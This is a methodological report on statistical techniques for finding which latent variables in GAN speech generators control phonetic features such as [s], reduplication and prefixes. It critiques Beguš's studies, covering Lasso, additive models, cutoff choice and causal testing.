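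These seven variables account for less than a third of the variation in the predicted log-odds, according to a rough calculation from their slopes and the standard deviation of 3.8. The other 70 variables in the model are individually weaker but together account for more of it. If an experimenter set each of the seven variables to the end of the training range that favours [s] and left the rest random, the fitted model would predict [s] in roughly 80% of outputs. The real rate should be somewhat lower because overfitting inflates the slopes.

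### The reduplication study

A second study, *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Beguš, 2020), uses the Lasso as its main tool and far fewer labels. It examines reduplication, in which a language copies part of a word to change its meaning. To reduplicate an unfamiliar word, a speaker must copy sounds from that word, because a syllable memorised from other words would give the wrong result. Critics of neural networks had argued that simple ones could not learn such patterns.

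The training data consisted of 996 recordings of invented words by one speaker of American English. Most of the words came in two forms, such as *pali* and *papali*. The 132 recordings of words beginning with [s], such as *sali*, never had a copied syllable. Beguš wanted to know whether the generator could still produce a word like *sasali*. To find out, he needed one latent variable that controls copying and another that controls [s].

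He trained a plain WaveGAN, generated 500 outputs and labelled each one twice, once for copying and once for [s]. He then fitted a separate Lasso to each set of labels, with λ chosen by ten-fold cross-validation. Two variables, z91 and z5, stood out for copying, and z17 stood out for [s]. (This z5 has nothing to do with the z5 of the earlier network.)

The 500 outputs and 100 latent variables give only five outputs per variable, the same ratio at which Sur and Candès found estimated slopes 1.5 times too large. If [s] was as common in the outputs as in the training data, only about 66 outputs contained it. An unpenalised fit would have been unreliable and might have failed because of separation, so the Lasso was a sensible choice.

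Beguš observes that a single variable seems to represent [s] here, compared with at least seven in the earlier study. He attributes the difference to the training data, which came from one speaker instead of 630. That is plausible, but the smaller number of labelled outputs could also contribute. Cross-validation usually selects a stronger penalty with 500 outputs than with 3,800, so the coefficients of weak contributors are more likely to be zero. Labelling a few thousand outputs from the newer network would show whether the regression still finds only one variable.

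Beguš also trained a ciwGAN on the same recordings, with two code variables and 98 latent variables. Copying appeared in 60 of 100 outputs with one code and in 22 of 100 with the other, so he needed a regression only to find a variable for [s]. He labelled 1,000 outputs, and z90 had the largest slope. However, these outputs came from only 500 different sets of latent values, each used once with each code, so they contain less information than 1,000 independent outputs would. If cross-validation puts one member of a pair in the test group and uses the other for fitting, the test is too easy and the chosen λ may be too small. Beguš doesn't mention keeping the pairs together.

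He then set the variables for copying and for [s] at the same time, using values far outside the training range. In the plain WaveGAN, setting z5 to −9.25 and z17 to −9.0 produced a copied syllable beginning with [s] in 4 of 100 outputs, one of which sounded like *suh-SEE-ree*. With z91 in place of z5, and z91 and z17 both at −8.5, only one output had such a syllable. In the ciwGAN, combining the code for copying with z90 produced such a syllable in about 33 of 100 outputs.

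Even four such outputs show that the plain generator can combine copying with [s], a combination absent from its training data. They are weaker evidence that z5 and z17 are the right controls. Beguš doesn't report how often such words appeared among the 500 ordinary outputs, and he doesn't report setting z5 or z17 alone. He relies on tests from the earlier [s] study to link Lasso slopes to actual control, but that study used a different network and many more labels.

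## Allowing curved relations with generalized additive models

All the regressions described so far, including the Lasso, assume that the log-odds of a feature change in a straight line as a latent variable increases, but in a generator they can follow a curve. Suppose that a latent variable moves the vowel from that of *tea* at −1, through the neutral first vowel of *about* near zero, to that of *spa* at +1, and that the researcher labels each output's vowel as full or neutral. Full vowels occur in 90% of outputs in the lowest and highest thirds of the variable's range, but in 40% in the middle third. The best straight line through these rates is flat at 73%, so the variable seems to have no effect. *Module 5 Cheat Sheet*, a page from a statistics course, describes a similar curve in real data, a U-shaped relation between a mother's age and the log-odds of a preterm birth.

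A generalized additive model replaces each slope with a curve:

logit P(feature) = α + f1(z1) + f2(z2) + … + f100(z100)

Each f is a smooth, a curve whose shape the software estimates from the data. If every smooth is a straight line, this is the linear model again. Adding a constant to one smooth and subtracting it from α would leave the predictions unchanged, so the software makes each smooth average zero over the sample. In the vowel example, the log-odds are 2.20 at both ends and −0.41 in the middle. If no other variables had an effect, α would be about 1.33, and the smooth would fall from +0.87 to −1.74 and rise back to +0.87.

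### Fitting a penalised spline

A curve that could take any shape would bend up at every output with the feature and down at every output without it. It would fit the sample perfectly and be useless for new outputs. To prevent this, the software builds each smooth from a small set of fixed curves, called basis functions, and estimates only their weights:

f(z) = β1·b1(z) + β2·b2(z) + … + β9·b9(z)

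The R package that Beguš used, mgcv, uses nine basis functions by default. A small set is usually enough. Wood (2020) explains in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions* that the error from using a limited set falls with the fourth power of its size. Doubling the number of basis functions cuts this error to a sixteenth, and it soon becomes negligible beside the random variation in the data.

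Nine weights can still produce a very wiggly curve, so the software also penalises bending. It maximises

log-likelihood − ½ × [λ1 ∫ f1″(z)² dz + … + λ100 ∫ f100″(z)² dz]

The second derivative f″ measures how fast the slope changes. Its square, added up over the variable's range, gives a total that is large for a wiggly curve and zero for any straight line. Each variable has its own λ, which sets how strongly bending is penalized. Wood illustrates this by fitting the same 100 data points three times with 16 basis functions. As the fit becomes smoother, this total falls from 377,000 to 110,000 and then to 2,500.

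The software can choose each λ by cross-validation, as with the Lasso, or by marginal likelihood. Marginal likelihood treats the penalty as a prior belief that smooth curves are more probable than wiggly ones, and λ sets the strength of that belief. The software then picks the λ that gives the observed labels the highest average probability over curves drawn at random from that prior.

Because the penalty holds the weights back, a smooth with nine weights is less flexible than nine free parameters would be. Its effective degrees of freedom measure how flexible it really is. In the simplest case, where the weights can be estimated separately, each one counts as

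I / (I + λs)

where I is the amount of information the data carry about that weight and s is the amount of bending it adds. The straight part of the curve has s = 0 and counts as 1. If the other eight weights each keep a tenth of their freedom, the smooth has 1.8 effective degrees of freedom. A very large λ brings the total down to 1, a straight line, and λ = 0 leaves it at 9. For comparison, *Module 5A Generalized Additive Models* reports a smooth for age with 3.31. The AIC of an additive model uses the sum of these values in place of the number of parameters.

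### Shrinking a whole smooth to nothing

The bending penalty can't remove a variable from the model, because the penalty is zero for a straight line however large λ is. Even a variable with no effect therefore keeps a slope. In *Practical variable selection for generalized additive models*, Marra and Wood introduced two modified penalties that can drop a variable in the same step that fits the curves.

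One method adds a small penalty on the straight part of the curve to the existing penalty, so a single λ controls both the bends and the slope, and a large enough λ flattens the whole smooth. The other method gives the straight part a separate penalty with its own λ. According to the course slides *GAMs*, the single-λ method assumes that slopes should shrink less than bends, while with two λs the relative shrinkage is estimated from the data. The slides also report that in Marra and Wood's tests both methods predicted significantly better than the alternatives and selected variables just as well.

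Both penalties are squared, so at a fixed strength neither would make a slope exactly zero. But the software also estimates the strength. If a variable contributes nothing, its λ can grow without limit, which shrinks the smooth to practically zero. Its effective degrees of freedom then fall below 1, towards zero.

### The additive models of the [s] study

Beguš fitted additive models to his 3,800 labelled outputs because he did not want to assume linear relations. His full model has a smooth for each of the 100 latent variables, for a total of 900 weights and an intercept. Without the penalty, that would be 0.24 weights per output, above the separation limit of about 0.21.

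He then simplified the model in three ways. He refitted it with the single-λ penalty, refitted it with the separate extra penalty, and, starting again from the full model, removed 38 smooths that were not significant at the 5% level. He reports the AIC of three of the additive models beside those of the two linear ones:

| Model | Degrees of freedom | AIC | Deviance (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
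| Additive, all 100 smooths | 108.94 | 1,018.38 | 801 |
| Additive, modified penalty | 88.06 | 1,031.03 | 855 |
| Additive, 62 smooths | 71.51 | 1,008.20 | 865 |
| Linear, all 100 variables | 101.00 | 1,036.04 | 834 |
| Linear, 77 variables | 78.00 | 1,007.06 | 851 |

The table leaves out the model with the extra penalty because Beguš chose its λ values by a slightly different criterion. Under that criterion its AIC is 1,008.46, almost the same as the 1,008.54 of the model with 62 smooths.

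With all 100 variables, curves fit better than straight lines, with an AIC 18 points lower, so at least some of the effects are probably curved. But the full additive model has only eight more degrees of freedom than the linear one. Across 100 smooths, that is enough for a few clearly curved effects or many very slightly curved ones.

The two reduced models have nearly the same AIC, at 1,008.20 and 1,007.06. This is weaker evidence against curves than it looks, because the models contain different variables. Beguš also used the AIC to decide which variables to drop from the linear model, which gives that model an advantage when the two are compared by AIC. A linear model with the same 62 variables as the additive one would have been a more direct comparison, but it is not among the six models he fitted. Another option is the method in *Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2015), which chooses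 between no effect, a straight line and a curve for each variable.

The smooths are better evidence that straight lines are adequate. In the model with the extra penalty, five of the seven strongest variables (z5, z11, z14, z26 and z49) have about 0.98 effective degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a straight line shrunk by 2%. z29 has 1.62 and z74 has 2.36, so the smooth for z74 probably bends noticeably. Beguš describes all seven as linear or nearly so.

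He also checked concurvity, which measures overlap between curves as the variance inflation factor does for straight-line relations. It shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the other smooths in a model could together reproduce a given smooth. High concurvity would make it hard to tell which variable an effect belongs to. All the values were below 0.3, which is about what independent draws should give. The other 99 smooths have 891 basis functions between them, and 891 unrelated columns can reproduce roughly 891/3,800, or 23%, of the variation in any curve by chance.

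The network's structure may explain why the effects are nearly straight. The fully connected layer adds up the contributions of all 100 latent variables, and moving one of them from −1 to 1 usually changes the total only a little. Most curves look straight over such a short stretch. Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't rule out a curved relation for a feature like the full vowel, which can occur at both ends of a range.

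All six models gave similar results, and the same seven variables stood out. The linear model was therefore good enough to find the strongest variables for [s] in this network and within the training range. All latent values in the sample were between −1 and 1, so the fits don't show the shape of the effects outside that range. For a new feature or a new network, it makes sense to fit the curves first, since this needs no extra labels.

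### What the chi-square of a smooth measures

A smooth has no single slope to report, so Beguš used its chi-square statistic to compare variables. The statistic measures how far the whole curve is from zero, relative to the uncertainty in its estimate. *On p-values for smooth components of an extended generalized additive model* develops the test behind it, which asks whether the smooth could be zero everywhere. For an unpenalised straight line, the statistic reduces to the square of the slope divided by its standard error. In the smaller linear model, the slope for z5 is 7.73 standard errors from zero, and 7.73² is 59.8. The corresponding smooth in the model with the extra penalty has a statistic of 57.1. (The supplement labels this column as F-values, but the numbers are the right size for chi-squares.)

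A large chi-square is evidence that a variable has some effect, but not that the effect is curved. A steep line and a deep U can have the same chi-square, so the researcher has to plot the smooth to see its shape and direction. Doubling the number of labelled outputs also roughly doubles the chi-square if the effect stays the same.

Beguš used tests of this kind to choose the 38 smooths he removed. A variable with no effect should be non-significant at the 5% level 95% of the time, so 38 non-significant results imply that at most about 40 of the 100 variables have no effect. This figure is rough because the p-values are calculated as if the estimated λ values were known, but it is consistent with the earlier estimate of at most about 30 from the linear models.

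### What every additive model misses

In an additive model, changing z1 shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the value of z2. Suppose instead that a feature has a probability of 0.9 when z1 and z2 have the same sign and 0.1 when their signs differ:

| | z2 negative | z2 positive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 negative | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| z1 positive | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

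Whatever value z1 has, z2 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability of the feature is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

The same holds for z2. Both variables have perfectly flat curves, although together they largely determine whether the feature appears. Raising z1 from negative to positive adds 4.4 to the log-odds if z2 is positive and subtracts 4.4 if z2 is negative. The best additive model sets both smooths to zero and predicts 50% for every output. Labelling more outputs would only make the estimates of zero more precise. A model that included the combination of z1 and z2 would reduce the deviance by 53%, almost as much as the linear model of [s] did with all 100 variables.

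Fixing z1 at +1 and leaving z2 random wouldn't expose the effect either, because half of the outputs would still have the feature.

Complete cancellation like this is an extreme case. If the probability is 0.9 when both variables are positive and 0.1 otherwise, raising z1 from negative to positive increases the average probability from 10% to 50%. An additive model will detect both variables but will still be wrong about how they combine. The best additive fit predicts 81% when both are positive, 19% when only one is, and 1% when neither is. A screening would rank the variables correctly here but give poor predictions for particular settings.

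Chen and Elsner observed interactions between latent variables in their French network. Such interactions may also matter for [s], since allowing curves reduced the deviance only from 834 to 801. The penalty may have flattened some real curves because there were only 271 positive outputs, but interactions and labelling errors probably account for most of the remaining deviance.

### Pairwise terms and tree ensembles

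One remedy is to add a term for a pair of variables, f12(z1, z2), which describes a surface instead of a curve. Wood builds such a surface by letting the weights of one variable's curve change smoothly with the other variable. He excludes the effects of the single variables, so the surface contains only the interaction. In one example, he models the probability of eye disease in people with diabetes from the duration of their diabetes, a measure of blood sugar, and body mass index. The three predictors form three pairs, and the fit shrinks the surfaces for two of these pairs to zero. The remaining surface, for blood sugar and body mass index, has 1.7 effective degrees of freedom.

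A hundred latent variables form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. With nine basis functions per variable, the surface for each pair needs 81 weights, so the researcher would have to estimate about 400,000 weights from 3,800 outputs. A simple product such as z1·z2 needs only one weight per pair, but that is still more weights than outputs. The researcher could use a Lasso or test the pairs one at a time.

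Testing the pairs separately at the 5% level would produce about 250 false findings if no pair had any effect. Keeping the chance of even one false finding near 5% would require an interaction to be about 4.4 standard errors from zero. The standard errors are also about 1.7 times as large as for single variables, because the product of two latent variables has a variance of 1/9, compared with 1/3 for one variable. The slopes in the [s] study have standard errors of about 0.17, so a product would need a coefficient of roughly 1.3 to pass, which is about as large as the strongest slopes in the study.

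To reduce the number of pairs, the researcher can test only pairs of top-ranked variables. Seven variables form 21 pairs, and 25 form 300. Testing these pairs could show how the strongest variables combine, but it would miss an interaction between two variables that have no effect on their own, because neither would rank near the top.

Tree ensembles don't require the interacting pairs to be specified. A decision tree splits the outputs by a threshold on one latent variable, then splits each part again, often by a different variable. The second split can differ between the two parts, so the tree can represent an interaction. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random sample of the outputs, with the variable for each split chosen from a random subset.

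However, trees can have trouble with complete cancellation. In the example with matching signs, splitting the outputs at z1 = 0 leaves two groups in which half the outputs have the feature, so the split appears useless. Splitting on z2 becomes useful only after the tree has split on z1. A tree that always picks the best immediate split among many variables will rarely start with z1. Even when a forest uses an interaction, its usual output is an importance score for each variable, which doesn't identify the other variable in the interaction.

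Beguš fitted a random forest of 2,500 trees, using samples with 271 outputs from each group. The same seven variables ranked highest on a common score that measures how well splits on a variable separate outputs with [s] from those without it, and the score again dropped sharply after them. On a second score, based on how much accuracy the forest loses without a variable's information, z5 ranked eighth and z74 eighteenth. The forest also misclassified 74.2% of the outputs that contained [s], so its agreement with the regressions is only weak evidence that the regressions missed no important interaction.

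## Ranking the variables by effect size and choosing a cutoff

The regressions give a slope or a curve for each of the 100 latent variables. To rank the variables, researchers have to reduce each result to one number, and how they do this affects how large the gaps in the ranking look. They then have to choose a cutoff.

### Four measures of an effect

The four usual measures give these values for z11 in the [s] study, with the last two calculated here:

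| Measure | Value for z11 | With ten times as many outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute slope, \|β\| | 1.36 | About the same |
| Chi-square | 62 | About 620 |
| Change in the rate of [s] across the training range | 9 percentage points | About the same |
| Share of the variance in predicted log-odds | 4% | About the same |

The absolute slope ignores the sign, since a variable that suppresses [s] is as useful as one that promotes it.

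Chi-square measures the strength of the evidence that an effect exists, so even a tiny effect can have a large chi-square if there are enough outputs. It is the square of the ratio of a slope to its standard error, and it grows in proportion to the number of outputs because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. For example, z11 would have a chi-square of about 8 with 500 outputs, while a variable with a tenth of its slope would reach 62 with 380,000 labelled outputs.

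Within a single fit, ranking by chi-square instead of slope size makes little difference to the order, because all the latent variables have similar standard errors. But chi-square grows with the square of the slope. If one slope is twice another, its chi-square is about four times as large, so a drop looks steeper in a plot of chi-squares than in a plot of slopes.

The change in probability is closest to what an experimenter wants to know. It is the difference between the highest and lowest points of the curve p_i(t), the rate of the feature when variable i has the value t and the others vary at random. Unlike the slope, it works for curved effects too, but it depends on how common the feature is. The effect that moves [s] from 3% to 12% would move a feature with a base rate of 50% from about 33% to 67%.

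Because the latent variables are independent, their contributions to the variance of the predicted log-odds add up, and each variable contributes β²/3. A variable's share of the variance is much smaller if the researcher measures variance in the label itself. By that measure, z11 alone explains only about 1%, because a shift of a few percentage points is small compared with the difference between an output that has [s] and one that doesn't.

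A researcher could estimate the change in probability without a joint model, by comparing outputs in which z11 is negative with those in which it is positive, but this is less sensitive. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan et al., 2016) points out that testing variables one at a time can lose power even when the variables are independent, because a joint model leaves less variation unexplained. In the [s] study, the slope for z11 is 7.9 standard errors from zero in the joint fit, and would be about 6.4 if z11 were tested alone.

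### The drop after the seventh variable

Beguš sorted the chi-squares from his four additive models and the absolute slopes from his two linear models, and plotted them together. In all six models, the values fall sharply after the same seven variables: z5, z11, z49, z29, z74, z26 and z14. He kept these seven for further tests. He set no threshold in advance and placed the cutoff where he saw the drop.

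Beguš concedes that this cutoff is "still somewhat arbitrary", since other latent variables probably influence [s] as well. The published fit supports this. Given the standard deviation of 3.8 in the predicted log-odds, the other 70 slopes in the smaller linear model must have a root mean square of about 0.67. The eighth-largest slope must be at least that large and is probably a good deal larger, compared with 1.27 for the seventh. So the drop separates strong effects from moderate ones, with no sign that the effects end there. Seven is a reasonable cutoff for someone who wants a few variables with which to control [s], but a claim that the generator represents [s] with seven variables would need more support.

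Chen and Elsner followed the same rule in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*. They ranked the variables of their English network by chi-square and kept the top seven because a considerable gap followed. When they set these variables by hand, only z13 and z90 strongly controlled whether the consonant was nasal. One possible reason is that they used chi-square with a common feature. If about a third of their 3,840 outputs had a nasal consonant, even a modest slope would have produced a large chi-square.

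### A prefix carried by one variable

A later study, *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations*, found a much clearer gap. Beguš trained a plain WaveGAN on invented words with and without a prefix, such as *onluru* and *luru*. The prefix was a vowel, sometimes followed by a nasal consonant. After 20,990 training steps, he generated 500 outputs, of which 211 (42.2%) had a prefix, and fitted a Lasso with ten-fold cross-validation.

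One variable, z16, had a far larger slope than the other 99. Most of the others also had non-zero slopes, so a non-zero slope would have been useless as a cutoff. Beguš then set z16 to −4.5, well outside the training range, and all 100 outputs had a prefix, compared with only one in 100 at +4.5.

Beguš contrasts this result with the [s] study. He now writes that the gap after the seventh variable in that study "is not substantial or categorical", although he called it substantial in the original paper. Because the same researcher described the gap both ways, the cutoff needs a numerical criterion.

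He attributes the difference between the two networks to less varied training data, as he did in the reduplication study. But the prefix network also trained for longer than the [s] network, a whole extra syllable changes the sound more than a hiss does, and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

### The largest estimate to expect by chance

A numerical criterion can start from the estimates that would appear if no latent variable had any effect. For a variable fitted alone, the standard error of its slope is then roughly

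SE ≈ 1/√(n × p(1 − p)/3)

where n is the number of outputs, p the rate of the feature, and 1/3 the variance of a latent variable. With 3,800 outputs and a rate of 7.13%, this gives 1/√83.9, or 0.11.

One such estimate would rarely be larger than 0.22, but the researcher looks at the largest of 100. The largest absolute value among 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations from zero. The chance maximum is therefore about 2.75 × 0.11 = 0.30. It depends heavily on the number of outputs and on how common the feature is:

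| Outputs | Rate of the feature | SE of a null slope | Chance maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 7.13% (the [s] study) | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 7.13% | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 42.2% (the prefix study) | 0.16 | 0.43 |

These figures are this report's own approximations, and they are too low for a joint fit. When a model with 100 variables predicts the labels well, most of its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and such predictions provide little information about any one slope. The strongest variables in the [s] study have standard errors of 0.17 to 0.18. If variables with no effect have similar standard errors, the maximum expected by chance is nearly 0.5. Overfitting raises it further.

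An average is also a lenient threshold, since the largest null estimate exceeds it in almost half of all samples. Keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% requires a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.6 in the joint fit.

The seven slopes, at 1.27 to 1.37, are more than twice the chance maximum, so chance can't plausibly explain them. Other slopes also exceed that maximum. The remaining 70 have a root mean square of 0.67 and none exceeds 1.27, so roughly ten or more of them must be above 0.5. A cutoff based on chance would therefore have kept more variables than the cutoff at the visible drop did.

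Noise alone also produces a drop at the top of the list. Among 100 variables with no effect, the largest estimate exceeds the second largest by a third of a standard error on average, and by more than one standard error in about 4% of samples. With 500 outputs and a rare feature, the standard error is 0.3 or more, so a single variable can stand out even if it has no effect.

Testing 100 latent variables at the usual 5% significance level would produce five false positives on average if none had an effect. In a well-known neuroscience example from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the researchers used a standard analysis and deliberately did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model that has random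 weights and so has learned nothing. Some measurements of the model's internals still correlated, at the 5% level, with whether a film review was positive.

### Why the top estimates are too large

Each estimated slope is the true slope plus a random error. Variables whose errors move the estimate away from zero are more likely to rank near the top, so the top estimates are, on average, too large in magnitude.

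Suppose 20 latent variables all have a true slope of 1, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.17. The seven largest estimates will average about 1.17, and the largest will be about 1.32, even though those seven variables are no stronger than the other 13.

The inflation is worse when effects are weak and samples are small. With 500 outputs and a 7% rate, a variable with a true slope of 0.3 can exceed the chance maximum of 0.8 only if its estimate is nearly three times the true value, so any such variable that a researcher reports will look much stronger than it is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions the same effect in brain research, where analysts found spuriously large correlations with behaviour because they used the same data to choose brain regions and to measure the correlations.

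Selection makes little difference when one or more variables have much larger effects than the rest, because the same variables would then rank at the top in almost any sample. This is probably true of z16 in the prefix study. It may also be true of the seven variables for [s], depending on how much smaller the eighth variable's effect is.

### Safeguards against false finds

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels among the outputs, which breaks any link between the labels and the latent variables. The researcher then refits the model in the same way and records the largest slope. After a thousand repetitions, the threshold can be set at the value that only 5% of these largest slopes exceed. This takes computing time but no extra labelling, and it accounts for the penalty, how often the feature appears, and the number of variables.

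In a joint fit, though, shuffling removes the real effects along with the false ones. The predicted probabilities all move back towards 7%, the standard errors fall from 0.17 towards 0.11, and the threshold comes out too low. The conditional randomization test that Candès and colleagues propose avoids this by replacing one variable at a time. For z11, the steps are these:

1. Fit the model and record the size of the slope for z11, or any other measure of its importance.
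2. Replace all the recorded values of z11 with new random numbers between −1 and 1, leaving the labels and the other 99 variables as they were.
3. Refit the model and record the new slope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the new slope is at least as large as the original one.

The resulting p-value is valid whatever the true relation between the latent variables and the label. The test needs only the distribution of the inputs, which Candès and colleagues note is known when the experimenter controls it, as with a generator. But the test takes a lot of computing. Testing 100 variables at an overall 5% level requires a p-value of 0.0005 for each variable, which takes about 2,000 refits per variable.

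To avoid inflated estimates for the top variables, the researcher can rank the variables on 1,900 outputs and measure the effects of the chosen ones on the other 1,900. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. In the second half, [s] should appear in about 9% of outputs when z11 is negative and 5% when it is positive, a difference of more than three standard errors. Halving the sample makes the ranking less reliable, but the researcher can instead rank on all 3,800 outputs, then generate and label new ones for the check.

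Stability selection tests the cutoff. The researcher ranks the variables on a random half of the outputs, records the top seven, and repeats this at least a hundred times. A variable that makes the top seven in nearly every half is a stable choice. If the eighth slope in the full sample were 0.3 below the seventh, the two would change places in about 10% of the halves, and more often if the gap were smaller. Reporting how often each variable makes the top seven would show readers how arbitrary the cutoff is. But all the halves come from the same labelled outputs, so a strong chance association in the full sample will also look stable.

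Another approach is to accept some false discoveries but limit their share. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of selected variables that have no effect, counted as zero if none are selected. The standard procedure, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a 10% rate among 100 variables, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/1,000, and selects the first k variables. Selecting exactly seven would require the seventh p-value to be at most 0.007. But the procedure needs valid p-values, which the software does not reliably provide for a fit like the one in the [s] study.

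Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. A knockoff is an artificial variable that behaves statistically like a real one but has no influence on the label. Constructing knockoffs is difficult when predictors are correlated. For latent variables, the researcher only has to draw 100 more random numbers between −1 and 1 for each output and never feed them to the generator. The Lasso then receives all 200 variables, and each real variable gets a score:

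W = |slope of the real variable| − |slope of its knockoff|

If a variable has no effect, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of variables with W below −t therefore estimates the number of false positives with W above t. Suppose 24 variables have W above 0.4 and one has W below −0.4. The strict version of the method adds one to the count below −0.4, giving an estimated false discovery rate of (1 + 1)/24, or about 8%.

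Because of the added 1, the strict version can never select fewer than ten variables at a 10% rate. It would suit [s], which dozens of variables seem to influence, but it could not select z16 alone for the prefix. The conditional randomization test is a better choice for a feature with one dominant variable.

The speech studies describe none of these safeguards when explaining how they chose variables. Their Lasso fits use cross-validation to choose the penalty, but not to check the ranking. In the [s] study, Beguš states that his models are exploratory and not meant for testing hypotheses. He relied on setting the chosen variables by hand and labelling the new outputs. Those outputs were not used in the ranking, so they also serve as held-out data, at least for the variables he set.

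Except for the held-out half, these statistical checks mainly test whether a variable has a real effect. In a generator, almost every latent variable may have some slight effect on almost every feature, so with enough labels nearly all of them would pass. The researcher therefore also needs to set a minimum effect size before looking at the results. For example, one could keep a variable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the size of its effect on the feature's rate is above five percentage points.

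### Agreement between models fitted to the same labels

Beguš supports his choice of seven variables by noting that all eight of his models rank them highest, though the random forest does so on only one of its two scores. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on an assumption peculiar to one method, such as linear effects or a particular penalty. This check is useful because analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data, as research groups did with one set of brain scans in a study cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

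But agreement of this kind provides little protection against chance or labelling errors. The eight models are all fitted to the same labelled outputs, so together they provide not much more evidence than one would. If the 271 outputs with [s] happen to have low values of a variable that has no effect, every reasonable method will find that association. Similarly, if the labeller tends to hear [s] when z14 is high, all the models will overestimate the effect of z14.

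In the prefix study, Beguš looked for the variable that controls whether the first vowel after the prefix is a front vowel, like that of *tea*. He fitted one Lasso to predict front vowels and another to predict back vowels, and both ranked z17 first. Their agreement adds little evidence, because almost every output that lacks a front vowel there has a back one, so the second model is nearly the first with its signs reversed. He got better evidence by generating new outputs. When he moved z17 from −6 to 6, the vowel changed from almost always front to almost always back.

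For the [s] study, labelling 1,000 new random outputs would check the ranking better than fitting a ninth model to the old ones. In a sample of that size, an effect as large as that of z11, tested alone, should be about three standard errors from zero. If a second person did the labelling, the check would also test whether the ranking depends on the first labeller's habits.

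## Testing whether the top-ranked variables control the feature

After ranking the latent variables, researchers set the top ones by hand and check whether the feature appears. It is tempting to see this step as the move from correlation to causation, but in a generator the regression already estimates a causal effect. The computer draws z11 at random, regardless of the other inputs, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. Apart from sampling error, outputs with low values of z11 therefore differ from outputs with high values only in z11 and in whatever z11 changes. For any value t,

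P([s] | z11 happened to be t) = P([s] | the experimenter sets z11 to t)

The difference between two such probabilities is the average causal effect of moving z11 from one value to the other.

### The generator as a randomised experiment

Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, apply this reasoning to sperm whale sounds. They trained a fiwGAN with five code variables on 2,209 recordings of codas, the short series of clicks the whales use to communicate. They drew 2,500 sets of values for the 95 latent variables. For each set, they moved one code variable in steps from −1 to 12.5, kept the other four at zero, and counted the clicks in each output. Raising one of the code variables by one unit added 0.096 clicks on average, while raising any of the others slightly reduced the number.

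They call this a "completely randomized experiment". It can show the effect on each individual output as well as the average, because the generator can produce a sound from the same 95 latent values at every setting of the code variable. A medical trial can't do this, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

The average effect of a latent variable depends on how the others are set. When the other 99 latent variables in the [s] study are random, moving z11 from +1 to −1 raises the modelled rate of [s] from about 3% to 12%. When the other 99 are all zero, the same move raises it from 0.06% to 0.8%. Both are causal effects of z11, but one is a poor estimate of the other.

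In an appendix, Beguš and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a code variable may depend on the latent variables, which they treat as a gap in a fully rigorous causal argument. Random draws still give a valid estimate of the average effect, but the average can't show whether the effect is similar in every output or large in some and reversed in others. The test also measures effects only on generated codas, so it doesn't establish whether real whales use the number of clicks to convey anything.

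Even if the regression estimates causal effects, setting the top-ranked variables by hand is worthwhile, mainly because a variable that ranked high by luck won't keep that advantage on new outputs. It also lets the researcher study values and combinations that random draws rarely produce. In the [s] study, the chance that a random draw puts all seven top variables within 0.1 of the ends that favour [s] is less than one in a billion.

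### Setting seven variables together

Beguš first set z5, z14 and z26 to 1 and z11, z29, z49 and z74 to −1, left the other 93 variables random, and generated 100 outputs. An [s] or an [s]-like sound appeared in 73% of them, compared with 7.13% of the original 3,800 outputs.

Given the sampling error with 100 outputs, the true rate is between about 64% and 81%. The linear model predicted roughly 80%, or somewhat less after allowing for overfitting. This was a demanding test because the data used to fit the model contained no output with this combination of values, and the prediction was still close.

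The labelling could have been stricter. Beguš left some [s]-like aspiration out of the original count, but the 73 include "[s]-like" sounds. He also labelled the outputs himself and does not report being blind to the settings. Doubtful cases could account for a few of the 73, but hardly for a tenfold increase.

A more serious limitation is that the test applies to the seven variables as a group. Suppose two of them had no effect on [s] and the other five had the slopes the regression estimated. The model would then predict [s] in about 55% of outputs, which is still nearly eight times the base rate. Anyone looking only at that result would conclude that the screening had worked, and could not tell which two variables had no effect.

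A small change to the design would have separated the effects of the seven variables. For each output, the computer could set each variable at random to one end of its training range or the other. A regression on the new labels would then estimate all seven effects from the same outputs. It would also need fewer labels, because a variable that is always −1 or 1 has three times the variance of one spread evenly between them. By a rough calculation from the published slopes, 1,000 such outputs would give estimates about as precise as those from the original 3,800. They would also show whether any two of the variables interact.

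### Setting 31 variables one at a time

To test variables individually, Beguš chose the 25 with the largest estimates and six more at intervals of five places further down the ranking. He set each in turn to 4.5 or −4.5, whichever the regression associated with [s], and generated 100 outputs. He gave the other 99 variables the same random values in every test, so they could not cause differences between the results. In total he labelled 3,100 outputs.

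He then used a beta regression, which is designed for proportions between 0 and 1, to compare the percentage of outputs containing [s] with the size of each variable's slope in the linear model. The two were clearly related (β = 1.44, z = 5.07, p < 0.0001). On the usual log-odds scale, a variable whose slope was one unit larger had about four times the odds of producing [s] in the new outputs.

When low-ranked variables such as z90, z9, z4 and z7 were set to extreme values, the rate of [s] stayed close to 7%. High rates therefore depend on which variable is extreme. This comparison is important because a high rate of [s] for z11 would mean little if an extreme value of any input could disturb the generator and produce a hiss.

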